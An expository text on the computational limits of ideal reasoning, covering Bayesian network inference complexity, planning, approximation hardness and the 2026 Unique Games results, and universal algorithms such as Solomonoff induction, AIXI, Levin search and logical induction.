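Degrees of belief can express a choice between alternatives, which Horn clauses can't. A reasoner can be 51 per cent sure that a patient has one disease and 49 per cent sure of another. Bayesians hold that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. They also hold that the agent learns by ruling out the possibilities its evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Evidence against an assumption can then lower its probability instead of causing a contradiction. But the agent still has to store the probabilities and calculate with them.

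### Storing the probabilities

A full joint distribution assigns a probability to every line of a truth table. The probabilities add up to 1, so the last can be calculated from the others, and n yes-or-no statements require storing 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Five statements require 31 numbers, and a hundred require about 10³⁰.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised this objection in *Change in View* (1986). He calculated that a person would need more than a thousand probabilities to be ready to update one belief on any combination of ten pieces of evidence. Twenty pieces would require a million, and thirty a billion. Harman concluded that finite creatures mostly have to accept or reject statements outright.

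Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, need far fewer numbers because they record only direct influences. Suppose the submarine's motor may stop because the hull leaks or because the battery is flat. A leak can also set off a moisture alarm, and a flat battery usually dims the lights. The network needs one number for the leak, one for the battery, two for the alarm (with and without a leak), two for the lights and four for the motor. That makes ten numbers instead of 31. A hundred statements that each depend directly on at most three others need at most 800.

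The team can then work out what probably went wrong. It assigns a probability of 0.1 to a leak and 0.2 to a flat battery. The lights stay bright with probability 0.9 if the battery is charged and 0.1 if it is flat.

| Leak | Flat battery | Probability beforehand | Chance the motor stops | Probability of this case and a stopped motor | The same, with bright lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
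| Yes | No | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| No | Yes | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

When the motor stops, the probability of a leak rises from 10 per cent to 0.06 ÷ 0.24, or 25 per cent. If the lights are still bright, the battery is probably fine, and the probability of a leak rises to 0.038 ÷ 0.056, or 68 per cent.

Harman's objection is therefore decisive against the full table but much weaker against a network, provided that each statement has few direct causes.

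### Getting answers out of a network

The team added up four cases because there were two possible causes. With n causes, the same method adds up 2ⁿ cases. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that, unless P equals NP, no method can compute exact probabilities in polynomial time on every network. This holds even when nothing has been observed and every statement is yes-or-no and depends directly on only a few others.

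Cooper's proof translates 3-SAT into a network. For the robot puzzle with five optional parts, a coin toss in the network decides whether the robot has each part. Each constraint has a statement that is true when the robot meets it, and a final statement is true when the robot meets them all. Two of the 32 possible robots meet the six original constraints, so the final statement has a probability of 2/32. Adding the seventh constraint rules out both robots and lowers the probability to 0. Anyone who can calculate this probability exactly can tell whether the constraints are consistent and can also count the solutions, which theorists believe is even harder.

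An approximate answer would often be good enough. When there are no observations to account for, a program can get one by simulating the coin tosses 10,000 times and counting how often the final statement comes out true. This usually gives the probability to within one percentage point, but it can't reliably distinguish a probability of 0 from one of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A program guaranteed to be right within a factor of two would have to make that distinction, so it could still solve SAT.

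Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that observations make approximation much harder. Once a reasoner has observed something, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate of a probability within any fixed margin below 0.5. A program that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller fixed margin on every network.

To see why, suppose a program could always get within 0.49 of the true probability. We could ask it how probable it is that the robot has an arm, given that the robot meets all the constraints. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above 0, so at least one permitted robot has an arm, and we include one. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 1, so at least one permitted robot has no arm, and we leave it out. Keeping each choice, we then ask about the camera and the other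 parts in turn. After five questions we would have a permitted robot if there is one, and the same method would solve any SAT problem with n variables in n questions.

### Treewidth

Networks with low treewidth are easy to reason with, however large they are. Low treewidth roughly means that the network resembles a tree, with few alternative routes between statements.

To find the treewidth, we first link each statement to its direct causes, and link any two causes of the same effect. We then group the statements into overlapping clusters and join the clusters into a tree. Every linked pair must share a cluster, and the clusters that contain any given statement must form a connected part of the tree. Of all such groupings, we choose one whose largest cluster is as small as possible. The treewidth is one less than the size of that cluster. The submarine's clusters are leak, battery and motor;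 leak and alarm; and battery and lights. The largest has three members, so the treewidth is 2.

A program can add up the cases inside each cluster and pass the totals to the neighbouring clusters. For n statements with treewidth w, this takes roughly n × 2ʷ⁺¹ steps. With 1,000 statements, a treewidth of 2 requires 8,000 steps, and a treewidth of 30 requires about 2 × 10¹², which takes 36 minutes at a billion steps per second. A model of a 100 × 100 image in which each pixel depends on its neighbours has a treewidth of at least 100, and the same method would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ years at that speed.

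In 2010 Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued that low treewidth is also necessary, because no algorithm could be efficient on arbitrary networks of unlimited treewidth. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it has not supported that conclusion since October 2026. Cooper's result, which assumed only that P differs from NP, still stands.

### Vaguer probabilities

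People rarely have exact probabilities, but Lingamneni (2013), in *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, argued that using ranges of probabilities instead makes decisions harder. The argument starts from an example by the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet costs $10 and pays $25 if a statement X is true, and a second costs $10 and pays $25 if X is false. Anyone who buys both is guaranteed a $5 profit.

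An agent that is 50 per cent sure of X values each bet at $2.50 and buys both without considering them together. An agent whose confidence in X spans the range from 30 to 70 per cent might judge each bet by its worst expected result, a loss of $2.50, and refuse both. To find the certain profit from taking both, this agent has to evaluate the bets as a package, and n bets form 2ⁿ packages. If the bets concern compound statements, working out whether a package always pays can amount to deciding whether a formula is valid, which is coNP-complete. The agent with exact probabilities doesn't have to search the packages, but it still has to calculate the probabilities.

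Lingamneni proposed that, if P differs from NP, a principle can bind rational agents only if a polynomial-time algorithm can follow it. On this view, heuristics would not make a harder principle binding, because a malicious bookmaker could offer exactly the bets on which they fail. A second proposal was that a principle requiring the agent to solve SAT gives no real guidance, since in the worst case the agent has to try every possible assignment. That proposal relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the algorithms that refuted the hypothesis are much faster than trying every assignment.

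### Planning

An agent that knows all the relevant probabilities still has to choose what to do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient that tastes good by itself considers each one only once, but may end up with ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, the customer would have to imagine every combination, and the number of combinations grows as fast as the number of possible robots did.

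Plans add a further difficulty because the order of the actions matters and a plan can be very long. In classical planning, the agent knows its starting situation and exactly what each action will do, and it looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Part of the reason is that the shortest plan may be too long to write down. Moving a tower of 64 discs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or 585 years at a billion moves per second. If actions only require statements to be true and never make any false, the agent can quickly find out whether a plan exists by carrying out every available action. Even then, finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

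When actions have uncertain effects, the difficulty of planning depends on how much the agent can see. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987) studied agents that move between listed states, with known probabilities and rewards. If the agent always knows its state, a program can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. But a robot described by n yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ states, so that time can still grow exponentially with n. If the agent sees only clues to its state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. Such an agent needs a response to every history of clues, and with two possible clues per step there are over a billion histories of 30 steps.

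Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon (1999) removed the limit on the number of steps. They proved that when the agent sees only clues to the state of its world, it is undecidable whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The corresponding question about total reward is also undecidable, even if the agent discounts later rewards.

With discounting, the agent can settle for an approximate answer. If each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, everything after step 100 makes up at most 0.003 per cent of the maximum possible total. A planner that stops there loses almost nothing, and a computer can in principle solve the shortened problem, though it may have to search an enormous number of histories. Madani and colleagues showed that without discounting, even approximating the best chance of success is undecidable.

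Stenseke concluded from results of this kind that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows if "perfect" means finding the best action in every situation the model can describe. The results don't show how well a machine could do in the situations it actually meets, or with good approximations.

### How close can an approximation get?

Some NP-hard problems allow approximations as close as anyone likes. Suppose the submarine team must choose from 100 parts, each with a weight and a value, to get the greatest total value the hull can carry. This is the knapsack problem. A program can round every value down to a multiple of some fixed amount, then build a table of the lightest way to reach each rounded total. Coarser rounding makes the table smaller and the answer less accurate.

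For n parts and an error of at most ε, the method takes on the order of n³ ÷ ε steps. With 100 parts, finding an answer within 1 per cent of the best takes about 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second on the billion-step machine. Trying every selection on the same machine would take 40 trillion years.

3-SAT can be approximated only up to a fixed limit. Its optimisation version, Max-3SAT, asks for an assignment that satisfies as many constraints as possible. Each constraint fails for only one of the eight combinations of values its three variables can take, so a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the constraints on average. A program can guarantee at least that share by setting one variable at a time, each time choosing the value that gives the higher average number of satisfied constraints when the remaining variables are set at random.

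Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed share of the constraints above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies them all. A polynomial-time program can always satisfy 700 constraints in a consistent list of 800, but none can guarantee 90 per cent on consistent lists of every length unless P equals NP.

Håstad's proof builds on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of the early 1990s. The theorem shows how to rewrite any proof so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably notice an error. Applied to constraints, it turns a list with a single unavoidable conflict into one where a fixed share of the constraints must fail. A sufficiently good approximation would then reveal whether the original list was consistent.

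Closely related problems can differ in how hard they are to approximate. *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances III* (2026) covers problems where every group of variables of a given size has a constraint and the aim is to break as few constraints as possible. For the simplest of three classes of constraint, a polynomial-time program can get as close to the best answer as desired. For the second, this takes slightly more than polynomial time. For the third, guaranteeing an answer within any constant factor of the best is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

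### The Unique Games theorem

Until October 2026, theorists did not know how good an approximation efficient algorithms could guarantee for many other problems. In Max-Cut, the aim is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) note in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* that the best known efficient algorithm guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum, while theorists had proved only that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard.

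Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002 to close gaps like this. A unique game can be pictured as a set of dials, each numbered 0 to 9, with rules that fix the difference between two dials. For example, dial B must be 3 ahead of A, C 4 ahead of B, and C 7 ahead of A, counting past 9 back to 0. According to *Hardness of Approximation*, the games are called "unique" because setting one dial in a rule leaves exactly one permitted position for the other.

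If some setting obeys every rule, it is easy to find. An algorithm can set one dial, use the rules to work out the others, and try another starting position if that fails. But if the third rule puts C 8 ahead of A, one of the three rules must fail, and the algorithm can't tell which one to give up just by following them. Khot conjectured that a few such conflicts make the problem hard. For dials with enough positions, it would be NP-hard to tell systems where some setting obeys 99 per cent of the rules from systems where no setting obeys more than 1 per cent. The same would hold for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

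On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof about unique games, which Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes as a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT. It turns satisfiable lists of clauses into systems where nearly every rule can hold at once, and unsatisfiable lists into systems where almost none can. The proof comes with 475 files in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check covers only the statement in the code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 38 of the release's 290 Lean developments do not state their paper's main theorem. Xie records the full statement for unique games.

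The theorem has wide consequences because of a 2008 result by Prasad Raghavendra about a technique called semidefinite programming. For example, if three robots that all interfere with one another share two radio channels, at most two of the three pairs can use different channels. The technique replaces each robot's choice of channel with an arrow of length 1. Two arrows at an angle θ score (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they coincide. The best arrangement puts all three arrows at 120 degrees to one another, for a total score of 2.25.

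The program then draws a random line through the centre and gives the robots on one side one channel and those on the other side the other channel. The line separates two arrows at 120 degrees with probability 120/180, so on average two of the three pairs get different channels, which is 0.889 of the score. The ratio is lowest at about 134 degrees, where it is 0.878. The guarantee for Max-Cut comes from this minimum.

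Raghavendra showed that, if P differs from NP and the Unique Games Conjecture is true, a similar method is the best possible for every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints of given types as possible. No polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee more than the worst ratio between the true optimum and the optimum of the version with arrows. A general algorithm can get arbitrarily close to that ratio, but it is far too slow for practical use. Given a proof of the conjecture, the result depends only on the assumption that P differs from NP.

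The same release supports the main applications separately. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists direct proofs that it is NP-hard to beat an approximation ratio of 0.878 for Max-Cut, and NP-hard to come within any fixed factor below two of the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who observed that the release also contains direct proofs for constraint problems in general.

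The exact ceiling is not always known. For SAT constraints with at most two variables, it is about 0.940. Lists that mix constraints of different lengths are harder, partly because a random assignment satisfies a one-variable constraint only half the time. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the ceiling for constraints of up to nine variables below 0.8734. The best proven guarantee for constraints of any length is 0.7968, so there is still room for improvement.

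Fei and colleagues proved that even when three colours are enough for a network, finding a colouring with any fixed number of colours, such as a thousand, is NP-hard. Ordinary maps are an exception because four colours are always enough for them. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that the three researchers hurried to publish after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof.

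All these limits concern guarantees in polynomial time. They do not imply that unique games take exponential time, and an older algorithm by Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer takes less. Xie explains that this algorithm is compatible with OpenAI's result because OpenAI's translation makes problems enormously larger. The limits also assume that P differs from NP, and Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the October results brought that question no closer to an answer.

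### Sampling

Cognitive scientists who model people as Bayesians have often answered the objection that their models are intractable by proposing that the brain approximates. *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij, 2011) rejects this answer, citing proofs, such as Dagum and Luby's, that approximating these computations is itself NP-hard. An algorithm that approximates well on every input the model allows is therefore no more tractable than the exact one. The paper accepts that brains may use approximation algorithms, but argues that a modeller must also identify the features of people's actual problems that make these algorithms fast. Fixed-parameter tractability offers a way to do this.

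A modeller also has to specify in what respect an approximate answer is close to the best one. If a patient has one disease with probability 51 per cent and another with 49 per cent, naming the second gives an explanation 96 per cent as probable as the best one, but the doctor would prescribe a different treatment.

Defenders of sampling, including Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum in *One and Done?* (2014), reply that good decisions need very little precision. Suppose one of two options is right with probability 0.8. An agent that knows this picks that option and is right 80 per cent of the time. An agent that draws one sample from the same probabilities and acts on it is right 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and one that follows the majority of five samples is right 77 per cent of the time.

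This answers the worry about precision, but drawing even one sample can be hard. The simplest way to sample robots that meet the six constraints is to generate robots at random and discard those that break a constraint, which keeps one in 16. With a hundred parts and a single permitted robot, this method would take about 10³⁰ attempts on average. Sampling can be hard for cleverer methods too, because any sample that meets the constraints is a solution to the SAT problem.

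Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that sampling is guaranteed to be efficient for networks with no probabilities close to 0 or 1, as long as the reasoner has observed only a few statements. The result doesn't cover the networks that encode SAT, because each constraint in them has a probability of either 0 or 1 of holding once the parts are chosen.

Another example is counting the ways to divide a group into pairs when only some pairs of people are willing to work together. Exact counting is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a SAT problem. But when each pair must have one person from each of two teams, a method from the early 2000s approximates the count to any desired accuracy by moving at random among possible pairings. Among the October results, Aaronson lists a fast randomised algorithm that works without the two-team restriction.

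Finding a single pairing is easy, which helps, but it isn't enough to make sampling fast. When every constraint has only two variables, a program can find a solution quickly, but approximating the number of solutions is still NP-hard.

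## Does an optimal reasoning algorithm exist?

An algorithm can be optimal without being fast. Even if every method for a problem is slow in the worst case, one may be nearly as fast as any other, and a reasoner that had it could stop looking for a better one. Since the 1960s researchers have designed several general-purpose algorithms with guarantees of roughly this kind. Some cannot run on any computer, and the guarantees for the rest allow enormous delays.

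### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program l bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ˡ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses count for more. The method discards every program whose output conflicts with the data and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

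Suppose a sensor has produced 01010101 and only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. The shorter program has 64 times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is 0 with probability 64/65, or 98.5 per cent. A 1 would rule out the shorter program.

Solomonoff's full method, which includes all programs, learns quickly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a limit on its errors that applies whenever a computer could calculate the true probabilities. If a predictor that knows those probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a number that grows like the square root of E. The choice of programming language has a limited effect. A translator lets one language run programs written in another, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest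 description by at most a constant (*Solomonoff induction*, 2026).

No computer can calculate the predictions exactly, because that requires knowing which programs will ever print the observed data, which is as hard as Turing's problem of telling whether a program ever stops. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints the data. The total approaches the true value from below, but nobody can tell how close it is.

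### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI treats every program that could be generating its observations and rewards as a possible environment, and again gives shorter programs more weight. It then works through all possible future sequences of actions and observations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

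The theory measures how much data an agent needs, but not how much computation. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with a key that is the product of two large primes. The decryption rule is short because it only involves factoring the key and applying a standard formula. AIXI needs very little data to learn a short rule, and the theory doesn't count the time spent factoring.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is incomputable whichever programming language it uses. Suppose some program could compute AIXI's choices. A computable environment could then run that program to predict each action, give no reward while the agent acted as predicted, and give the maximum reward forever once it did anything else. AIXI's expected reward from acting as predicted would fall towards zero, but its expected reward from deviating would not, because this environment is one of the programs AIXI considers.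 AIXI would eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

They also measured how far from computable it is. In their view, an ideal agent can guide practical work only if it is limit computable, meaning that some program produces a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that Solomonoff's predictions meet this standard. AIXI as Hutter defined it does not, because to choose the best action it may have to establish that two actions are exactly equal in value, which no approximation can do, however close.

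Another obstacle is that the original formula counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, after which the world ends, while another earns 0.01 and then nothing more in a world that continues forever. The formula selects the second action. Leike and Hutter changed it to count rewards in futures that end, and allowed the agent to choose an action within a small margin of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, which means that a real computer could run it and produce provisional answers, but no one could say when to trust them. Part of the problem is planning, which is undecidable even in much simpler worlds that the agent can only partly observe.

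### Levin's universal search

In 1973, in the same paper as his work on NP-completeness, Leonid Levin described an algorithm that a computer can run. The algorithm, called universal search or Levin search, applies to problems whose answers are quick to check. It runs all programs in parallel, giving each program of length l a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the running time, and checks their outputs until it finds a correct answer.

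Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple variant by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, program 3 on every second step left after that, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Every program gets turns, so one that never stops cannot hold up the others.

If some program of l bits solves the problem in T steps, including the time to check its answer, universal search takes at most about 2ˡ × T steps. Nobody has to know what the program is or even that it exists. The table shows the search time when the program takes 1,000 steps and the machine performs a billion steps per second.

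| Length of the solver | Slowdown factor | Steps for universal search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³³ | 40 quadrillion years |

A hundred bits can store about 12 characters of text. For a one-kilobyte solver, the slowdown factor has more than 2,400 digits.

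The factor depends on the solver and stays the same as the input grows, so complexity theorists, who study growth, can ignore it. By this measure, if P equals NP, universal search already solves every consistent SAT problem in polynomial time. In October 2026, AI systems found an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes less than exponential time, which implied that universal search had achieved the same rate of growth on consistent 3-SAT problems since 1973. Nobody had noticed because the constant factor is too large for the improvement to show on any input a computer could hold.

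Levin's 1984 paper *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, which went online in 2026, describes the method another way. For each possible answer, the search can add the length of a program that generates it to the logarithm of the program's running time, and try the answers with the lowest totals first. One more bit of program then adds as much to the total as doubling the running time.

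Universal search requires a quick way to check answers, which excludes many problems. In the robot puzzle, it would eventually find one of the two robots permitted by the six original constraints, but with the seventh constraint added it would run forever, because no robot satisfies all seven. It also doesn't help find a distant digit of π, since the obvious way to check the digit is to calculate it again.

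### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's 2002 algorithm checks proofs about programs instead of checking answers. The user supplies an exact specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it. The algorithm then does three things at once:

1. It spends 10 per cent of its time listing all possible proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program always gives the specified result within a stated time limit, the algorithm adds the program to a list.
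2. It spends another 10 per cent calculating what those time limits amount to for the input at hand.
3. It spends the remaining 80 per cent running whichever listed program has the lowest limit so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches whenever a faster program turns up.

Hutter proved that, for any program that provably solves the problem within t steps, his algorithm needs at most 5 × t steps, plus a multiple of the time it takes to calculate t, plus a constant. The slowdown factor of 2ˡ no longer multiplies the main running time, but it appears in the other two terms, where it is even larger.

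Suppose the user specifies the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps. Volker Strassen discovered a faster method that takes on the order of n²·⁸¹ steps. Hutter's algorithm would eventually find and use Strassen's method, even if no human had thought of it. But the constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the proof could be written in 1,000 bits, which is very optimistic, Hutter's formula gives a constant of around 10³⁰⁹ steps. The schoolbook method wouldn't take that many steps until the matrices had about 10¹⁰³ rows.

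The algorithm can store the proofs it finds, so it incurs most of this overhead only once. Hutter asked whether searching for programs with the slowest-growing running times typically produces programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. He thought his own algorithm, Levin's and the fast methods for matrices suggested that it does, though he allowed that people might not have found better ones. He also noted that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which include most decisions people face.

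### AIXItl and the Gödel machine

A computable version of AIXI has to limit the programs it considers. Hutter wrote in his first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, that the best imaginable result would be an agent that uses t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as any other agent given the same number of steps. He suspected that no such agent exists and settled for one that takes longer.

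That agent, AIXItl, competes with all programs up to l bits long that use at most t steps per cycle. Before it starts, it searches all proofs up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle, it runs every one of these programs for t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

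With programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps each, AIXItl needs about t × 2ˡ steps before every action. If l is 100 and t is 1,000, that is about 10³³ steps. The initial search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Hutter thought AIXItl could be implemented directly only in toy environments, if at all.

The guarantee also has limitations that a faster computer wouldn't remove. AIXItl ignores any program that can't prove its actions are good, even if the program acts well. Because control can pass to a different program in every cycle, each program must be able to continue plans that others began. Hutter compared this to taking over another player's game of chess.

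Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, whereas the search procedures in Hutter's and Levin's methods never change. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, code and goal, along with the available information about its environment. It makes a change only after proving that making it now would serve the goal better than carrying on unchanged. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, points out that carrying on unchanged includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A change that passes this test is therefore the best available, given the axioms and the way the machine currently searches.

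A Gödel machine could in principle reduce the constants that are fixed in Hutter's algorithm. But it has to find its first improvement with its original searcher, which is a form of universal search and isn't guaranteed to find one in a reasonable time. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. This can happen because no proof follows from its axioms or because the proof is too long for it to find.

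### Problems with no fastest algorithm

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest algorithm, even approximately. For one such problem, given any program that solves it, another program takes only about the logarithm of the first one's running time on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first takes a billion steps, the second takes about 30. There is also a program that much faster than the second, and so on without end. This is possible because each improvement may begin only at larger inputs than the last. Hutter notes that the programs in such a sequence keep getting longer, and that no algorithm can generate the sequence.

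Blum's theorem is consistent with the guarantees above. Hutter's guarantee compares his algorithm only with programs that have proofs of correctness and speed, and he observes that the theorem makes this restriction essential. Problems with quickly checkable answers can't have an endless series of such large improvements, apart from savings in the checking itself, because universal search is slower than any solver by at most a constant factor. Blum constructed his problems for the proof, so they are weak evidence about the problems people want to solve, but they rule out a single algorithm that is close to the fastest for every problem.

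In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which establish another kind of limit. If all possible problems count equally, every method performs equally well on average. For example, a predictor that has seen 0101 must guess whether the next bit is 0 or 1. If both continuations count equally, every predictor is right half the time, and the same is true after any other beginning.

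Almost all the sequences in this average have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Solomonoff's method does better than chance because it gives patterned sequences more weight. This weighting assumes that the world favours such sequences, and the theorems show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

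Universal search comes within a constant factor of the best solver for every checkable problem, but the constant can be very large. Suppose one of about a million boxes contains a prize and nothing indicates which. A program that goes straight to the prize must contain the box's number, which takes 20 bits. Universal search is slower than this program by a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million, which is no better than opening every box.

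### Logical induction

Solomonoff's method deals with uncertainty about the world but not about mathematics. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be as sure of every mathematical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner can't be 10 per cent sure that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although that is a sensible estimate for anyone who hasn't calculated the digit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a market-based standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. As trading continues, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner meets the standard, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader that chooses its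 trades in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This condition implies that the price of every share eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 and sell it above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time without ever risking much. The condition rules out a trader who can do this forever. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to each possible value of a distant digit of π, if the digits have no pattern that a fast program can exploit. It also assigns high probability to many theorems long before the slow process proves them.

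The researchers also constructed an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, giving less money to those later in the list. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whether the unproved statements turn out to be true or false.

"Logical Induction" does not give a running time for its algorithm. The time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices, but it is clearly very long. To keep traders within their budgets, the algorithm goes through a truth table of the statements they have traded, skipping the lines that existing proofs rule out. Cherniak's ideal computer could not finish such a table for 138 beliefs.

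A faster version would still have no computable time limit for recognizing provable statements. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable rule can give, for every provable statement and every price below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a day by which the statement's price will have risen above that level. The price of an unprovable statement always stays some distance below a dollar, so a computer could use such a rule to tell which statements are provable, and no algorithm can do that.

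The standard is partly a matter of choice. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the restriction to polynomial-time traders "rather arbitrary", since one could just as well require prices to withstand exponential-time traders. The original paper describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### What is "optimal up to a constant" worth?

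Universal search's guarantee is worth very little for problems of realistic size. If the best SAT solver is one kilobyte (8,192 bits) long, the guaranteed running time is worse than that of trying every assignment until the problem has more than 8,192 variables. By then both methods may need more than 2⁸¹⁹² steps. For a solver of any ordinary length, the guaranteed time is either no better than brute force or too long to wait for.

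The constant also depends on the programming language. A designer could define a language in which a chosen solver is one bit long, and universal search in that language would run at half the solver's speed. All universal searches are within constant factors of one another, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer this language to one in which the same solver takes a million bits. Hutter mentions that Schmidhuber and others have used versions of Levin search successfully on difficult machine-learning problems.

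The choice of language can be disastrous for an agent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter described languages in which a short program describes a world where any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI would give this world so much weight that it would follow the routine and never find out whether the threat was real. Hutter had called AIXI optimal in the sense, among others, that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. The 2015 paper proved that every agent is optimal in this sense.

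In 2003 Hutter defended the approach by arguing that it reduces artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions", and that a formal theory can be a great step forward even if nobody can compute it. The theory does define precisely what it means to learn from scratch in an unknown world. But a reasoner with a deadline needs to know which algorithm does best in the time available. This is the problem of bounded optimality, and it can't be solved with a guarantee that ignores constants.

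### Shrinking the constant by learning

Solomonoff suggested in the 1980s that experience could reduce the constant. If many useful programs contain the same component, a reasoner can give that component a short name. Programs that use it become shorter, and each bit saved halves the time universal search takes. If experience reduces a 100-bit solver to 20 bits, the search in the table above takes one second instead of 40 quadrillion years.

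*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) applied this idea to language models, which generate text one piece at a time and can reason by writing out intermediate steps. A model assigns a probability to each possible line of reasoning. If a successful line has T steps and probability p, a search that divides its effort well finds it in at most about 2 × T/p steps. Training can raise p, which shortens the search in the same way a shorter program would.

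Achille and Soatto recommend that the search keep several attempts open and return to each with more time, as a mathematician might set aside an unpromising approach to a proof and come back to it later. If the model instead finishes each attempt before starting the next, a few attempts that go on almost indefinitely can make the average search time infinite, even if most attempts are short.

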